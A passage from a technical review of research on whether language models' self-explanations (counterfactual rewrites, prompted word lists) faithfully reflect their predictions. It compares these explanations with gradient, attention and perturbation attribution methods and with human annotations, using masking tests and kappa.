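| o3 | 100.0 → 49.6 | 100.0 → 40.3 | 100.0 → 31.8 |

Under the first prompt, the changes were far too large. OpenAI's o3 had an average excess distance of 0.42 on house prices, on a scale where 1 is the distance between opposite extremes. When it had to make a house expensive, it chose the largest house available in 46% of cases. That answer is almost certain to work, but it doesn't show where the model's prediction changes. Under the second prompt, the edits that worked were close to the smallest possible, but most edits were too small to change the prediction. Across all models and tasks, the models found the exact smallest change in 2.9% of cases under the first prompt and 14.9% under the second.

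Mayne and colleagues tested two other explanations for the failed edits. On the income task, 91.4% of Llama 3.3 70B's failed edits also failed under all 50 rewordings of the prediction prompt, so small shifts in the decision boundary between prompts don't explain most of those failures. An inability to calculate distances also seems unlikely, because o3 found the nearest of four houses in all 1,000 trials. The more likely obstacle is that a model has to predict its own answer to a case it hasn't yet seen. The researchers found no attempt to do this in 30 reasoning texts from DeepSeek-R1 70B, which often wrote about the decision boundary as if it belonged to another system. Instructing the model to imagine its own answer to each candidate raised its success on house prices only from 21.4% to 23.3%.

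Film reviews may be easier, since "awful" has obvious opposites, unlike a floor area of 3,000 square feet. But the difference between the two prompts suggests that with reviews, too, a high flip rate may just mean that the model changed a lot of the text.

### Larger models, and a rationale before the rewrite

*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* tested ten models from the Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5 families on film reviews and a two-label version of e-SNLI. All its prompts asked for minimal changes. With the plain prompt, the share of film-review rewrites that changed the label rose from 3.0% for the smallest Llama model (1 billion parameters) to 82.4% for the largest (70 billion), and from 16.6% to 94.0% for Qwen. Across the whole experiment, the share rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size, though it can't keep rising at that rate because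 the best models are already above 90%.

Mayne and colleagues saw no clear link between a model's general ability and its success. The two findings are compatible because their smallest model had 27 billion parameters, so they didn't test the range where most of the improvement occurs. They also compared each edit with the smallest one that would have worked, while the newer study could measure only how much of the original text survived.

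Larger models also edited more of the words that people had marked as evidence. The study computes

precision = edits inside the marked passages / all edits

and averages it over the three prompts. On film reviews, precision rose from 33% for the smallest Llama model to 50% for the largest, and from 30% to 59% for Qwen.

The study also varied the rewrite prompt. The plain prompt supplied the text and its label in a new session. A second version kept the original classification in the chat. A third version asked which words had caused the label, then told the model to change only a minimal set of those words. Asking for the rationale first gave the highest precision in 15 of the 20 combinations of model and task, and also gave the edits closest to the original in 15. Keeping the chat history gave the highest flip rate in 12.

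The paper's figures only partly support its conclusion that asking for a rationale first makes the rewrites less faithful. Doing so gave a higher flip rate than the plain prompt in 11 of the 20 combinations, and the average was 63%, compared with 62% for the plain prompt and 65% with the chat history. The flip rate fell most clearly for the larger Qwen models on film reviews, from 94.0% to 82.9% for the 72-billion-parameter model. This is probably because the model could change only the words it had named, so the rewrite couldn't make up for anything important the list left out. The third prompt is therefore a useful test of the list.

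### What a successful rewrite proves

Madsen and colleagues illustrate the method with a job application. Llama-2-70B rejects a candidate for a senior software job whose CV lists a biology degree. Asked for a minimal edit that would make it accept the candidate, it replaces the degree with one in computer science, and in a new session it accepts the edited CV. Because the answer changed, they count the explanation as faithful, and from that they infer that the biology degree was the reason for the rejection.

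The check proves only that putting a computer science degree in this CV is enough to change the answer. The model might have rejected the candidate for lack of experience, and the new degree might have outweighed that. It might also have rejected the same CV with the degree left blank, in which case the word "Biology" had no effect. The candidate may find the result of the check more useful than knowing what the original decision rested on, but it doesn't establish what that was.

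Hiding words and replacing them had different effects on the Ned Kelly review. With "awful" and "worst" hidden, Llama-2-70B still labelled the review negative. When asked to rewrite it with the opposite sentiment, which the prompt didn't name, the model changed "awful" to "fantastic" and "worst" to "best", and in a new session it labelled the result positive. The complaints about the setting and the accent may have been enough for a negative label until the rewrite added strong praise, in which case "awful" and "worst" were not necessary for the original label.

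That rewrite changed ten of the review's fifty words. It turned the Australian story into an American one set in Australia, gave Ned an Australian accent and corrected the misprint in his name. The edit's success doesn't show which of these changes mattered. A tester can find out by restoring the original words one at a time and classifying each version in a new session. If the label stays positive with "Irish" back in place, replacing it was unnecessary. The tester can then mask the remaining words in the original to check whether the first prediction depended on them.

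Even a small, successful edit doesn't show that the model can identify how it reached its prediction. As with masking, a person may do just as well by guessing, since most people could turn a hostile film review into a friendly one. A fair baseline would be edits of the same size by a person or another model.

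## Comparison with gradient, attention and perturbation methods

Comparing a prompted rationale with a computed one is a stricter test than comparing it with a person's guess, because an attribution method works from the run that produced the label. Fayyaz and colleagues compared prompted rationales with those from attention weights, gradient saliency and Input×Gradient on Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. They could use only prompting on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo, because those models' weights are closed. Their paper exists in two versions with partly different results. The second covers 300 sentence pairs from e-SNLI, 300 claims with evidence from FEVER, and about a hundred short biographies of medical staff in five occupations.

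Fayyaz and colleagues computed attributions by running the classification prompt and tracing the label word back to the input, but they obtained the prompted rationale by asking the model a separate question about the text. A poor result for prompting therefore shows that a question about the text doesn't recover the words that mattered, but not how well the model would answer a question about its own decision right after making it in the same chat.

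### When the label barely depends on the text

Fayyaz and colleagues tested the open models before and after fine-tuning (further training on labelled examples of the task). Before fine-tuning, masking the whole input changed under 2% of the labels that Llama-2 and Mistral gave on e-SNLI and FEVER, too few to compare the methods by masking words.

An experiment in the first version suggests that the labels depended on the instruction. For one e-SNLI pair that Llama-2 wrongly labelled "entailment", Input×Gradient put most of its weight on the word "entailment" in the instruction, which lists the allowed answers, and very little on the two sentences. Fayyaz and colleagues then let the methods choose words from the instruction as well. Masking the words chosen by Input×Gradient changed 97% of Mistral's labels and all of Llama-2's, compared with about 2% when only the sentences were available.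 Part of this effect is trivial, because a model that can't read the names of the allowed labels will struggle to produce one. But when the models themselves were asked to choose from the whole prompt, masking the words they listed changed 69% of Mistral's labels and only 9% of Llama-2's, which suggests that Llama-2's lists mostly missed the influential words that Input×Gradient had identified.

e-SNLI poses an obstacle besides label bias, and it seems to lie at least partly in the task itself. GPT-3.5 clearly used the sentences, since masking every word changed 89% of its labels. But masking the words it named when prompted changed 41% or 44% of labels, depending on the prompt, and masking random words changed 41%. On the biographies, masking the words it named changed 21 to 25% of labels, compared with 5% for random words.

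### Masking after fine-tuning

To get models that used the text, Fayyaz and colleagues trained the open ones on 5,000 labelled examples of a task. They used LoRA, a technique that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. No human rationales were involved. The first version of the paper gives these shares of e-SNLI labels that changed, with the number of masked words capped at the number that annotators had marked:

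| Words masked | Mistral-7B | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | 33% | 45% | 37% |
| Prompted, longer request | 37% | 50% | 47% |
| Prompted, shorter request | 40% | 55% | 51% |
| Attention | 48% | 61% | 49% |
| Gradient saliency | 53% | 55% | 55% |
| Input×Gradient | 45% | 53% | 56% |
| Words marked by annotators | 50% | 60% | 62% |
| Everything | 66% | 63% | 77% |

Prompting does slightly better than choosing random words for every model here, but usually worse than attribution methods. The exception is Llama-2, where the shorter request did slightly better than both gradient methods. Shortening the request from a bulleted set of instructions to two sentences improved results by 3 to 5 points. For Llama-3, that is nearly half of the gap between the longer request and Input×Gradient.

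The second version reports much worse results for prompting. Its flip rates for prompting on e-SNLI are 16% for Mistral, 33% for Llama-2 and 22% for Llama-3, compared with 41 to 46% for Input×Gradient and 27 to 28% for random words. Prompting therefore fell below random words for two of the three models, whereas in the first version it did so for none. With the longer request, prompting and Input×Gradient rank in the same order in both versions, so that part of the finding looks fairly solid. It is much less certain that prompted words are better than random ones on this task.

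The first version reports how many words the test actually masked, which allows an estimate of how much wrong counts and words that don't occur in the input lowered prompting's flip rate. When Mistral was asked for two words on e-SNLI, the test masked 1.8 on average, which changed 30% of labels. Masking two words chosen by saliency changed 46%. Going from one word to two raised saliency's flip rate by 6 points, so the missing 0.2 words account for about 1 point of the 16-point gap. For Llama-3, the same estimate is 1.5 points of a 9-point gap.

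Missing words can't explain the second version's low figures either, unless its lists lost far more words than the first version's. If flips rise in proportion to the number of masked words, Mistral's lists would have to be missing about two fifths of their words for the flip rate to fall from the random rate of 27% to 16%. In the first version, e-SNLI lists of up to five words were missing at most a tenth.

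On the biographies, missing words greatly affected one of Llama-2's results. When it was asked for a single word, the test could mask only 0.2 words per text on average, and under 1% of labels changed, compared with 14% for saliency. When it was asked for four words, the test masked 3.7 of them, and 20% of labels changed, compared with 16% for saliency. Most of the one-word answers never reached the masking step, so the low one-word result does not show that the model failed to identify the words that mattered.

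Models often listed more words than requested, and the cap on list length discarded some that mattered to the prediction. When Fayyaz and colleagues removed the cap, the longer request's flip rates on e-SNLI rose by about 14 points for every model, to 51%, 65% and 61%. These rates were higher than Input×Gradient's for Mistral and Llama-2 and about the same for Llama-3, but the comparison isn't fair because the prompted lists now covered more of the text. The request asked for the top words without specifying an order. If a model listed them in the order they appear in the text, a test that kept only the first few would drop words from the second sentence.

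Prompting did best on the biographies. Before fine-tuning, masking the words Llama-3 named when prompted changed 45 to 46% of its labels in the first version, compared with 41% for Input×Gradient and 36% for saliency. After fine-tuning, the lead over Input×Gradient shrank to less than a percentage point, or about one biography. Attention did worst, at 5%, compared with 6% for random words. Attention had been the best method for Llama-2 on e-SNLI, so how well an attribution method does can change with the model and dataset.

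### Which words agree better with annotators

In the first version, Fayyaz and colleagues concluded that prompting generally agreed better with human annotators before fine-tuning. In the second, they concluded that attribution agrees better in most cases. The second version's F1 scores, with the number of words copied from the annotators, were as follows (the arrows lead from before to after fine-tuning):

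| Model | Method | e-SNLI | FEVER | Biographies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Prompting | 40.1 → 35.3 | 26.2 → 26.5 | 44.1 → 45.0 |
| Mistral-7B | Input×Gradient | 40.5 → 42.7 | 36.4 → 39.2 | 40.1 → 45.4 |
| Llama-2-7B | Prompting | 45.7 → 44.3 | 20.9 → 20.4 | 49.8 → 50.5 |
| Llama-2-7B | Input×Gradient | 35.4 → 46.4 | 31.0 → 38.1 | 37.8 → 35.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | Prompting | 43.1 → 30.0 | 28.8 → 32.6 | 60.0 → 59.8 |
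| Llama-3-8B | Input×Gradient | 44.6 → 49.2 | 35.3 → 36.3 | 45.6 → 46.7 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Prompting | 52.5 | 43.2 | 60.8 |
| None | Random words | 26.5 | 33.9 | 22.0 |

Input×Gradient leads in five of the nine combinations of open model and dataset before fine-tuning and in seven afterwards. Using the best of the three attribution methods instead gives the same counts. Some of these leads are tiny, such as 0.4 points for Mistral on e-SNLI before fine-tuning.

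The first version had no FEVER results. Without FEVER, prompting leads in four of the six remaining combinations before fine-tuning, so the change in the conclusion depends on the added dataset. FEVER is an odd basis for that change, since attribution won there mainly because prompting did so badly. All three open models' prompted words scored below random words on FEVER, before and after fine-tuning. Input×Gradient was at most 2.5 points above random before fine-tuning, and for Llama-2 it was below random.

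How people marked the evidence probably explains part of this. For a claim that the Lincoln-Douglas debates happened in Alton, Illinois, the annotators marked "Alton, on, October, 15", a run of text that includes a preposition. Mistral returned "Lincoln", "Douglas", "Illinois" and "debates", which are sensible keywords, but the annotators had marked none of them. A model asked for key words will rarely name "on", while a random selection picks such words as often as any others. GPT-4 Turbo returned the Alton date without "on", and was the only model that scored clearly above random.

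Fine-tuning raised Input×Gradient's agreement with human annotators on e-SNLI for every model, and the score rose with accuracy over the ten rounds of training. Prompting's agreement fell on the same task, by 13 points for Llama-3. The training examples contained only labels, so a model that learns to classify sentence pairs apparently comes to rely on words that people also consider important, and gradients can reflect this. In one example, the trained Llama-2 had high attributions on "dog" and "cat", the two words annotators had marked. Llama-2's answers to a separate question about the text did not improve, and Llama-3's got worse, perhaps because training it to output one of three labels damaged its ability to produce a good list of words.

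### Ranking the parts of an article

A larger model and a question about the model's own output might give prompting a better chance. Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, tested both in summarization. A summary has no single label whose score could fall, so their method, MExGen, first has to turn the effect of a deletion into a number. If the model's token probabilities are available, it uses

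S(x) = (1/ℓ) Σ log p(y_t | y_<t, x)

where y is the original summary, ℓ is its length in tokens, y_<t is the part before token t, and x is the article with something deleted. A low S means that the model would no longer be likely to write that summary. If only text is available, MExGen has the model write a new summary and uses a second, smaller model to measure how well it matches the old one.

MExGen deletes sentences to find the important ones, then splits those into phrases and repeats the process. The simplest variant drops one unit at a time, as in occlusion. The other two adapt LIME and SHAP so that the number of model runs grows only in proportion to the number of units, and they never drop more than a few units at once.

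For the comparison, the prompt gave the model its summary and the article, divided into numbered units, and asked for those "most important for you to produce this summary". The model had to return only the numbers, in order of importance. This removes nearly all of the matching problems that affected the word lists, and it asks about the model's own work. Monteiro Paes and colleagues then deleted units in ranked order until a fifth of the tokens were gone and took the area under the curve of the resulting drops, so higher is better. The ranges cover MExGen's three variants:

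| Model | How the drop was measured | Articles | MExGen | Prompted ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-3.3-8B | Token probabilities | XSUM | 18.9–19.0 | 9.5 |
| Granite-3.3-8B | Token probabilities | CNN/Daily Mail | 16.9–17.4 | 7.1 |
| Granite-3.3-8B | Match between summaries | XSUM | 14.2–15.4 | 12.4 |
| Granite-3.3-8B | Match between summaries | CNN/Daily Mail | 11.0–11.9 | 8.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Match between summaries | XSUM | 12.3–12.7 | 10.5 |
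| DeepSeek-V3 | Match between summaries | CNN/Daily Mail | 13.5–14.1 | 13.5 |

When measured with token probabilities, MExGen's scores are roughly double those of Granite's own ranking, or higher. With the text-only measure the gap is much smaller, and for DeepSeek-V3 on CNN/Daily Mail the prompted ranking ties with the simplest MExGen variant. DeepSeek-V3 is far larger than Granite, so size may help, but the study didn't have DeepSeek's token probabilities, so it is unclear whether the gap would be larger under that stricter measure.

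The test also favours MExGen, and this is hard to avoid. MExGen searches for the units whose deletion lowers a certain number, and the evaluation then deletes those units and records the same number. The prompted ranking was not chosen to lower that number. When Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared MExGen with a version of SHAP, they also computed the explanation with one measure and scored it with another, and MExGen could still do better. So the shared measure probably doesn't account for all of MExGen's lead over prompting, but a two-to-one ratio between the areas doesn't mean its explanations are twice as faithful.

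The units also differ in length, so MExGen divides each unit's score by its number of tokens before ranking. A short phrase then ranks above a long sentence with the same effect. If the model returns only a ranked list of unit numbers, there are no scores to divide. If it put long sentences first because they contain more, it would quickly use up the allowance of deleted tokens.

### Matching records with newer models

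*Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (Teofili, Firmani and colleagues, 2026) compares the methods on ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-8B. Entity resolution means deciding whether two records, such as entries in two shop catalogues, describe the same thing. One example pairs a Nikon D850 with a Nikon D750. The model should answer "no", and a good explanation should give high scores to "D850" and "D750" and a low score to "Full-frame".

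The models returned the answer and the scores in one reply, scoring either whole fields or single words. The prompts described what a score means but not how to work it out, because Teofili and colleagues wanted to see what models produce without being given a procedure. One prompt only made the request, another told the model to reason in steps, and a third included ten solved examples with explanations.

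They compared these scores with two perturbation methods built for record matching, both of which need only the model's replies. LEMON is a variant of LIME. CERTA looks for a third record that would change the model's answer, copies its values into one of the original records bit by bit, and counts how often each change is needed for the answer to flip.

To score an explanation, the researchers removed the top 10% of features, then the top 20%, and so on up to 90%, and measured how accurate the model still was. The area under that curve should be small, since accuracy should collapse early if the right words go first. For single words with Claude, averaged over ten datasets, the areas were:

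| Explanation | Area (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Claude, plain request | 0.18 |
| Claude, reasoning in steps | 0.19 |
| Claude, with solved examples | 0.13 |
| LEMON | 0.06 |
| CERTA | 0.03 |

The perturbation methods are clearly better, but Claude's scores were still somewhat informative. Its F1 on the intact records averaged about 0.90, so if removing words had no effect, the area between 10% and 90% would be roughly 0.7. Deleting the words Claude ranked highest removed most of that area. Teofili and colleagues report no area for randomly chosen words, so we can't tell how much of the drop any deletion would cause. CERTA also has a built-in advantage much like MExGen's, since it selects features by whether changing them flips the answer.

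The prompted scores varied with the prompt and with whether the model scored words or whole fields. For the same record pair, Claude's rankings of fields under two different prompts had an average correlation of 0.31 to 0.37, where 1 is full agreement. ChatGPT-5 was more consistent, at 0.61 to 0.66. For all three models, the average word score within each field had almost no correlation with the score the model gave to the whole field. If a model ranks the "model name" field first but gives high scores to words from other fields, at least one of those explanations is wrong.

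Claude's explanations also scored much worse on this measure when its answer was wrong, with a gap of 0.47 for the plain request but only 0.09 with solved examples. The other two models showed almost no gap. Teofili and colleagues read Claude's gap as a possible sign of rationalising after the fact. It is hard to interpret, though, because the measure tracks accuracy. If removing the words behind a mistake leads the model to answer correctly, accuracy rises, and a good explanation of the mistake scores badly.

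### What each method costs

The computed explanations that take the least computation require access to the model's weights. Attention scores come from a single forward pass, and a gradient method adds one backward pass, regardless of the text's length. Fayyaz and colleagues chose their three methods partly because they take little enough computation to run on large models. For anyone with an open model and the technical skill, the choice between asking the model and computing an explanation therefore depends more on access, memory and effort than on computation.

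Methods that only query the model cost far more, and the cost grows with the text.

| Method | Runs for one explanation | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Rationale in the same reply as the label | none beyond the prediction, but a longer reply | text |
| Rationale from a separate prompt | one | text |
| Attention | one forward | weights |
| Saliency, Input×Gradient | one forward and one backward | weights |
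| Occlusion | one per unit, plus the original | text or probabilities |
| MExGen's version of LIME, for larger models | about one per sentence, then one per phrase in the article | text or probabilities |

An article of 30 sentences and 120 phrases would need about 150 runs with MExGen's version of LIME, compared with one for the prompted ranking. In the study of record matching, prompting took the least computation and the perturbation methods took by far the most.

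Teofili and colleagues use this difference in a hybrid called Ellmer. It collects the top features from the model's own explanations under all three prompts, keeps the ones named most often, and uses CERTA or LEMON to test only those. When the features are single words, it starts with five and adds more if their combined scores are too low, up to the whole text. With Claude, the hybrid's areas were 0.05 using CERTA and 0.09 using LEMON, only 0.02 and 0.03 worse than the full methods. The paper's abstract reports a saving of up to a factor of ten, while its results section reports ten to a hundred times fewer tokens.

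This is perhaps the most encouraging result for prompted rationales in these comparisons. The models' lists seem to contain most of the words that mattered, though mixed with others and in a poor order, since a search confined mainly to those lists could hardly have done so well otherwise. The rule that widens the search may partly explain the result, but the search needed little computation, which suggests that the rule seldom widened it very far.

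### Why the studies disagree

Huang and colleagues found that prompting performed about as well as occlusion and LIME, but their test results barely changed when words were deleted, and they used a much reduced version of LIME. So the later studies, which mostly found that prompting did worse, don't imply that models have become worse at explaining themselves.

The task matters at least as much as the method. A biography that mentions "surgical training" and "MRCS", a surgeons' qualification, contains a few words that point to one occupation. A reader would choose those words and a classifier very likely uses them too, so a model can give a faithful answer just by picking the words that look relevant. In the sentence pairs of e-SNLI, the label depends on how the words of the two sentences relate, and the words that seem most relevant may have little effect on it. This would explain why the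 words GPT-3.5 chose scored well above random on biographies but no better than random on e-SNLI, even though the requests were similar.

A metric can favour the method it resembles, as in the comparisons with MExGen and CERTA. Input×Gradient has no such advantage in a masking test because it doesn't mask anything. Fayyaz and colleagues' comparison is therefore the least affected by this bias of the three, although they asked the model the least suitable question.

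None of the studies uses the same inputs to compare gradient rationales with those the model gives when asked about its own decision, with random words and equal rationale lengths as controls. Such an experiment is feasible with any capable open model. For now, there is good evidence that computed rationales do better than prompted ones on sentence pairs, summaries and records, but the size of their lead depends mostly on the experimental set-up.

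## Agreement with human annotators

Prompted rationales tend to do better when researchers compare them with words that people marked than when researchers mask the words in the rationale and rerun the model. Two studies, one by Brandl and Eberle and one by Randl and colleagues, made both measurements on the same lists. In both studies, the models' lists resembled the human marks more than computed rationales did. Fayyaz and colleagues found the opposite for most of their tasks, so the result depends partly on the task and on how researchers measure agreement.

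### F1 and kappa

The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, can reward a model for naming more words even if it chooses them at random. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It compares the agreement between two sets of marks with the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of words that both sides mark or both leave unmarked. The chance level p_e is the share on which they would agree on average if each side marked as many words as it actually did but picked them at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

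Suppose annotators marked 6 words of a 20-word review, and a model also names 6, of which 4 are the same. Both sides marked 4 words and both left 12 unmarked, so p_o is 16/20, or 0.80. The chance level is 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.58, which gives a kappa of 0.22/0.42, or 0.52. The table compares this list with three worse ones:

| Words the model names | Shared with annotators | F1 | p_o | p_e | Kappa |
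|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| 6 | 2 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.05 |
| 16 | 5 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.03 |
| all 20 | 6 | 0.46 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.00 |

A random list of 6 words would share 1.8 words with the annotators on average, and a random list of 16 would share 4.8, so the second and third lists are about as good as random ones. F1 still rises from 0.33 to 0.45 between them, and it rises slightly again if the model returns the whole review. Kappa stays close to zero in all three cases.

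Kappa can't reach 1 if the model and the annotators mark different numbers of words. On a 20-word input, a model that names 16 words, including all 6 the annotators marked, gets a kappa of only 0.19. A low kappa can therefore mean that the model chose the wrong words, too many words or too few.

### Film reviews in three languages

Brandl and Eberle chose kappa for these reasons and used it to compare human marks, prompted rationales and layer-wise relevance propagation. They tested Llama-2-13B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Mixtral-8x7B. They built each computed rationale from the tokens with the highest relevance scores, taking as many as the annotators had marked.

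Brandl and Eberle took their film reviews from two annotation studies with different procedures. In the first, about eight crowdworkers per sentence chose a label for 263 English sentences and then marked the parts that supported it. Brandl and Eberle dropped the marks of anyone who had chosen the wrong label and kept the words that about half of the remaining people had marked. The second study covered 250 sentences in English, Danish and Italian. Two native speakers with linguistic training annotated the sentences in each language, and they saw the correct label before marking anything.

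On both English sets, kappa between the models and the annotators was 0.53 to 0.60, except for Mixtral, which reached only 0.32 to 0.35. Mixtral's lists were unusually short, about half as long as the annotators' on the first set. Even if the annotators had chosen every word on its lists, its kappa would have been about 0.57, so the short lists explain part of its low score.

Every model except Mixtral also had a higher F1 with the annotators than the 0.5 to 0.6 that groups of annotators had with one another in the original study. But the prompt gave each model a maximum number of words to mark, based on the annotation, while the annotators had to decide for themselves how much to mark. The higher scores therefore don't show that the models are better than people at finding the evidence.

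In Danish and Italian, Llama-3.1 did about as well as in English, with a kappa of 0.54 to 0.59. Mixtral improved to 0.44 in Danish. Llama-2 and Mistral fell from above 0.5 to between 0.2 and 0.4, which is usually called fair agreement. Brandl and Eberle nevertheless conclude that the models' rationales in these languages agree with people at least as well as the English ones do. They cite scores of 0.46 to 0.74 for Danish and Italian and 0.40 to 0.69 for English, which don't match their kappas and appear to be F1 scores. Annotators marked 37 to 38% of the tokens in Danish and Italian but 33% in English, and Mistral also named more, which raises F1 even if the choice of words is no better. By kappa, two of the four models did clearly worse outside English. Some of the drop may come from the annotators, who were different for each language.

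### News articles about forced labour

The second task was much harder. Annotators had read 989 English news articles and marked the passages that showed any of the International Labour Organization's 11 signs of forced labour. Brandl and Eberle used the four most common signs. They gave the model the definition of one sign at a time and asked whether the article contained evidence of it. If the model correctly answered yes, they asked it for a rationale.

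| Sign of forced labour | Tokens marked by annotators | Kappa between annotators and models |
|---|---|---|
| Abuse of vulnerability | 5% | 0.06–0.16 |
| Abusive working and living conditions | 6% | 0.15–0.27 |
| Excessive overtime | 4% | 0.15–0.37 |
| Physical and sexual violence | 7% | 0.24–0.44 |

Llama-3.1 generally agreed best with the annotators here too. The order of the signs makes sense, since a passage about violence is easier to recognise than one about an employer exploiting someone's weak position.

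For abuse of vulnerability, the models' most frequent words suggest much closer agreement with annotators than their kappas do. Seven of the eight words that Llama-3.1 named most often were also among the eight that annotators marked most often, including "workers", "forced" and "children". But a word such as "workers" can occur dozens of times in an article, and kappa depends on which occurrences the model picks. Five of the annotators' eight words are also among the most common in the whole collection, so almost any selection from these articles would contain them. A user could easily overrate a list of words because they look sensible at a glance.

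List length also affects agreement here, because Llama-3.1's lists contained more than four times as many tokens as the annotators marked in these articles. A list of that average length would have a kappa of only about 0.30 even if it included every word the annotators marked.

People agreed with one another far more than the models agreed with them. On 100 articles that two annotators both read, the passages they both marked made up 73% of everything either marked. This is equivalent to an F1 of roughly 0.84, and kappa would be almost as high because the marked passages are short. The task therefore has fairly clear answers, and the models missed many of them.

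Human agreement isn't always so high. Brandl and Eberle's 2026 version of the study adds claim verification and tests Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 alongside Llama 3 and Mistral. The annotators' kappa with one another on the new task was 0.36. If people agree that little, we can infer almost nothing about the quality of a model's list from its low score.

### Different words with the same effect

Relevance propagation agreed with the human marks hardly better than chance on nearly every dataset. The main exceptions were the two Llama models on the second English set of reviews, where kappa was just above 0.13. Brandl and Eberle found that the most relevant tokens were usually in the instruction, for example in the question or the definition of the sign. Annotators could mark only the review or article, and this mismatch probably explains part of the disagreement.

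They then masked the words from each kind of rationale and measured how far the probability of the correct label fell. As a control, they masked as many random words as the annotators had marked. Human marks, prompted rationales and relevance propagation had about the same effect overall, and the best method varied with the model and task. For example, on articles about excessive overtime, masking the words humans had marked lowered the probability more than masking the words Mistral had listed.

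This result is odd if one takes the test at face value, because the computed words overlapped with the human ones only about as much as chance would predict. Two such different selections can have equal effects if a text contains several separate clues, any of which supports the label, or if masking a few words barely matters. The importance of the instruction suggests the second explanation for at least some of the tasks, since only words in the text were masked. Fayyaz and colleagues had the same problem with Llama-2 on sentence pairs.

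The prompted lists also differed in length from the other two kinds, and masking favours long lists, such as Llama-3.1's for abuse of vulnerability. Brandl and Eberle therefore provide good evidence that prompted rationales agree with people better than relevance propagation does, but much weaker evidence that the two are comparably faithful.

### Where one word settles the label

Randl and colleagues chose two tasks that differ in how many words matter. In titles of food recalls, experts marked the one or two words that gave the reason for the recall, such as "salmonella". In film review excerpts of one to three sentences, the evidence was spread over up to six marked passages. The models that wrote the rewrites, Gemma-2B, Gemma-7B and Llama-3-8B, also named the most important phrases in each text.

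Randl and colleagues compared these phrases with rationales computed by three methods. The first was Input×Gradient. The second multiplied the last layer's attention weights by their gradients. The third, their own Inverted Gradient, estimates how much each token's internal representation would have to change to produce a given change in the output.

For each text, the correlation between every pair of rationales was calculated. If two rationales mark the same number of tokens, this correlation equals kappa, so it also corrects for chance agreement.

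On the food recalls, the models' phrases correlated with the experts' marks, and both correlated with Input×Gradient. The attention method correlated with them only for Llama-3, and Inverted Gradient showed no clear correlation with any of the others. On the film reviews, none of the computed rationales correlated with the human marks or with the phrases the models named. The models' phrases resembled the human marks to some extent, but the overlap ranged from an exact match on some reviews to none on others.

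Randl and colleagues therefore think that the link between the phrases a model names and its gradients is indirect. If the title of a recall mentions salmonella, an expert will mark that word, the classifier will probably depend on it, and the model will name it when asked, all because the word determines the label. When a review only implies its opinion, there is no such obvious word, and the correlation between the model's phrases and its gradients disappears.

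The masking test hid a fifth of the tokens at a time, starting with either the most or the least important. The human marks, the models' phrases and Inverted Gradient did best overall on the food recalls. On the film reviews, the human marks again did well for the two larger models, but the models' phrases did no better than the computed rationales.

Across the two tasks, the models' phrases and the human marks had their main advantage when the least important tokens were removed first. Randl and colleagues warn against reading this as greater faithfulness. Computed methods often give high scores to punctuation and other tokens that help the model parse a sentence. These tokens may affect the model's output even though people wouldn't call them evidence for a label.

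In their 2025 extension, Randl and colleagues tested models with 1 to 70 billion parameters on three tasks and reached much the same conclusion. The models' lists mostly agreed with human judgement but did not fully follow the models' decision process. The researchers describe such a list as the model's "guess" at an explanation, based on its training data.

### Whether the models imitate annotators

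These results led Randl and colleagues to suggest why prompted rationales pass masking tests. Human marks pass them even though the annotators know nothing about the model, and the models' lists resemble human marks. So the lists may pass because they name the words a person would have marked, which also influence the classifier. This would not require the model to have any access to its own decision.

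A model could learn from human writing to pick the words a person would pick. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) suggests that extensive training on human language is a key reason models can write convincing explanations. The paper is mainly about step-by-step reasoning, but a list of important words should be easier to imitate, since reviews, essays and school exercises are full of people pointing to the words that support a conclusion.

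Fayyaz and colleagues found that masking the words annotators had marked changed more of Llama-3-8B's labels than masking the words the model itself had named. If the model was imperfectly imitating human marks, that would explain this result. It would also explain why prompting did better on biographies than on sentence pairs.

Other results fit this argument less well. On the food recalls, Inverted Gradient was among the most faithful methods although its rationales didn't resemble the experts' marks, so a rationale doesn't have to look human to pass. Randl and colleagues found no clear connection on that task between a method's correlation with people and its faithfulness. On the forced-labour articles, the models' lists often had little in common with the human marks but did about as well as them when Brandl and Eberle masked the listed words. In the 2026 version, some models' rationales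 beat the human ones. If the lists passed only because they copied human choices, a poor copy should usually do worse. However, these results don't refute the argument, because longer lists and a weak masking test could also produce them.

A larger problem is that when a model decides for the reasons a person would, its rationale should agree with human annotations whether it reports its own decision accurately or imitates what people would mark. If "salmonella" determines the label, for example, both accurate reporting and imitation would list that word. The two lists would differ only when the model relies on something that people would not mark.

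The newsgroup classifier that relied on the header word "Posting" suggests one such test. An experimenter could train a language model until it depends on a similarly meaningless word, then ask for its rationale. The experimenter would first have to confirm by masking that the model depends on the word, and would have to word the request without hinting at it. If the model names the word and a copy without that training does not, imitation of annotators can't be the whole explanation. If it names religious words instead, the imitation argument gains support.

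Another test would swap lists between models. Suppose Llama and Mistral each name three words in the same reviews, and the experimenter masks each list separately for both models. If each model's own list changes its labels more often than the other model's list does, then each list contains something specific to the model that wrote it. If the same model's list works better on both, a good general reader could have written it. Neither Randl and colleagues nor Brandl and Eberle ran this comparison, although Brandl and Eberle had rationales from four models for many of the same texts.

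The models in the 2024 study classified food recalls poorly, with an F1 averaged over the six hazards of 0.30 to 0.36, yet their phrases agreed with the experts' marks. The experts had marked the true reason for the recall, so agreement when a model chose the wrong hazard could be imitation. It could also be faithful, because a model might depend entirely on the word "salmonella" and still choose the wrong hazard. Separate results for right and wrong labels, with a masking test for each, would help to distinguish these cases.

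For now, imitation explains much of the evidence well, but the experiments on agreement can't show that it is the correct explanation. Other kinds of experiment give more direct evidence on whether models have any information about their own decisions.

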